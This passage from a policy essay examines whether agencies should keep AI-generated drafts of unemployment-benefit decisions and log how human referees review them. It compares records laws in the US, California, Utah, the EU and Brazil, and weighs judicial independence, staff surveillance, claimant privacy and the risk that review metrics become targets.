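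US federal records regulations predate AI drafting but may cover AI drafts. They require an agency to keep a working draft if staff circulated it for purposes such as approval and it contains unique information that helps to explain a decision. A draft sent to an adjudicator for signature seems to meet the first condition, but not every draft clearly meets the second. A draft denial that the adjudicator rejected helps to explain how the agency arrived at a grant, but a draft signed unchanged contains nothing that the final decision lacks. An agency that kept only the changed drafts would also need to log the unchanged ones to tell an unedited draft from a missing one.

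M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses, but has no rule on keeping drafts. In their interim guidance, the federal courts also ask staff to verify AI output.

| Law or rule | Applies to | Keep the draft itself? | Record system events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code section 13663 | AI-drafted police reports | Yes, as long as the report | Yes: user and footage |
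| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI, from December 2027 for benefits and courts | Not named | Yes, for at least six months |
| Brazil's Resolution 615, rule on AI-assisted rulings | Courts | No | Yes: that AI helped |
| US federal records regulations | Federal agencies | Sometimes | No |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | No | Monitoring, with no set log fields |
| Utah's 2025 law | AI-drafted police reports | No | No, but notice to readers and the officer's certification of review |

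None of these rules covers a state unemployment agency such as Nevada's. The state's own retention rules and its contract with Google determine whether its referees' drafts are kept.

### Secrecy and judicial independence

Judges need to be able to change their minds in private, because a judge who expects someone to read every deleted sentence may become reluctant to revise. American courts have long protected this privacy. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that courts should not question officials about the mental process behind a decision, and compared those officials to judges.

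This is a good argument against saving every keystroke but a weak one against saving the AI's first draft, because that draft existed before the adjudicator had formed any view. An agency can keep the first draft and the signed decision and discard everything in between. It would lose the order in which the adjudicator made changes, but few of the measures need that. Comparing the two texts still reveals what the adjudicator rejected, so only auditors should have access to the draft.

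Claimants may disagree. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored SB 524 because it believed everyone in a case deserves to know who wrote the police report. Defendants have a particularly strong case for knowing, because a police report records what a witness says happened and a lawyer may need to question the officer about a single sentence. But a benefit decision must be justified by its stated reasons, which the claimant can already read.

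But a claimant who suspects that nobody read the decision might need the draft to justify asking for it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed questions about an official's reasoning after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior," and the draft might be the only evidence that could support such a showing. An agency could address this by letting an independent auditor examine the file at the claimant's request and report whether the decision should be reconsidered.

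Another worry is that managers might use the numbers to influence decisions, which would threaten judicial independence. A referee who changes many denials to grants could face questions that a colleague who makes few changes does not. Congress exempted federal administrative law judges from the performance ratings that other civil servants receive. In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions. The ban reflects how seriously judges take this danger, though it leaves open what a court may record for its own audits.

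Publishing only grouped figures meets much of this objection. An office can report that its referees changed the result in 4 percent of cases without saying who changed which. But the group has to be large enough. In an office with two referees, each could work out the other's rate by subtracting their own cases, so small offices would have to combine their figures with those of other offices or publish less often.

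### Staff surveillance and claimants' privacy

People doing skilled work can find it intrusive to be timed. An agency can make timing logs less intrusive by recording only when someone opens a draft or an exhibit and when they sign, without tracking keystrokes or mouse movements. It can also delete individual times once it has computed the office's figures and any challenge to the decision has ended.

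The log can help adjudicators too. If a careful referee signs a correct draft unchanged, a record of the exhibits she opened may be her only evidence that she checked it. If proper review takes 25 minutes a case and the schedule allows five, grouped times from the log support a request to management for more staff better than a complaint would.

A stored draft can be worse for claimants than an ordinary copy of their file because it may preserve an allegation of theft that the AI invented and the referee removed. To address a similar problem, California provides that an AI draft of a police report does not count as the officer's statement. A benefits agency could label drafts as unadopted machine text, keep them apart from the official file and bar staff from using them in later claims.

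Keeping the data inside the agency also helps. In the Colorado trial, for example, Magesh and colleagues logged edits and times in the agency's secure system.

Removing personal details before storage can also remove evidence of revisions. In the sample Axon published for its edit summaries, the software replaces names, addresses and dates with general labels. If a benefits agency did this, a referee's correction from April 22 to April 29 would be stored as a change from "date" to "date."

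A filter for common patterns has a similar weakness. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a feature that learns a department's preferred style from pairs of drafts and reports. The feature keeps only patterns that occur in more than 60 percent of pairs and deletes its working copies within six hours. These are sensible protections for a tool that learns whether officers write "vehicle" or "car," but auditors need to find rare changes. If referees corrected a wrong statute in 3 percent of cases, the filter would discard that pattern.

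### When scores become targets

Any figure that affects people's careers will change how they work. Referees could meet a target for opening exhibits by clicking through every file in a few seconds, so it would be as easy to satisfy as Draft One's minimum-change setting.

The usual remedy is to separate audit from staff discipline. An audit team holds the list that matches codes to names, managers see figures for the whole office, and each referee can see their own figures. Referees then have less to gain from padding their edits and more reason to report a fault in the tool instead of working around it.

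The separation can't be absolute. If auditors find that someone has signed hundreds of wrong denials within seconds of opening them, the agency owes those claimants new decisions and cannot leave the same person deciding cases. It could decide in advance that no score or log entry is grounds for discipline by itself. A suspicious pattern would lead to independent second decisions on a sample of that adjudicator's files. The files would go to the body that already handles complaints about adjudicators only if the second decisions revealed serious errors, and that body would judge the original decisions rather than the scores.
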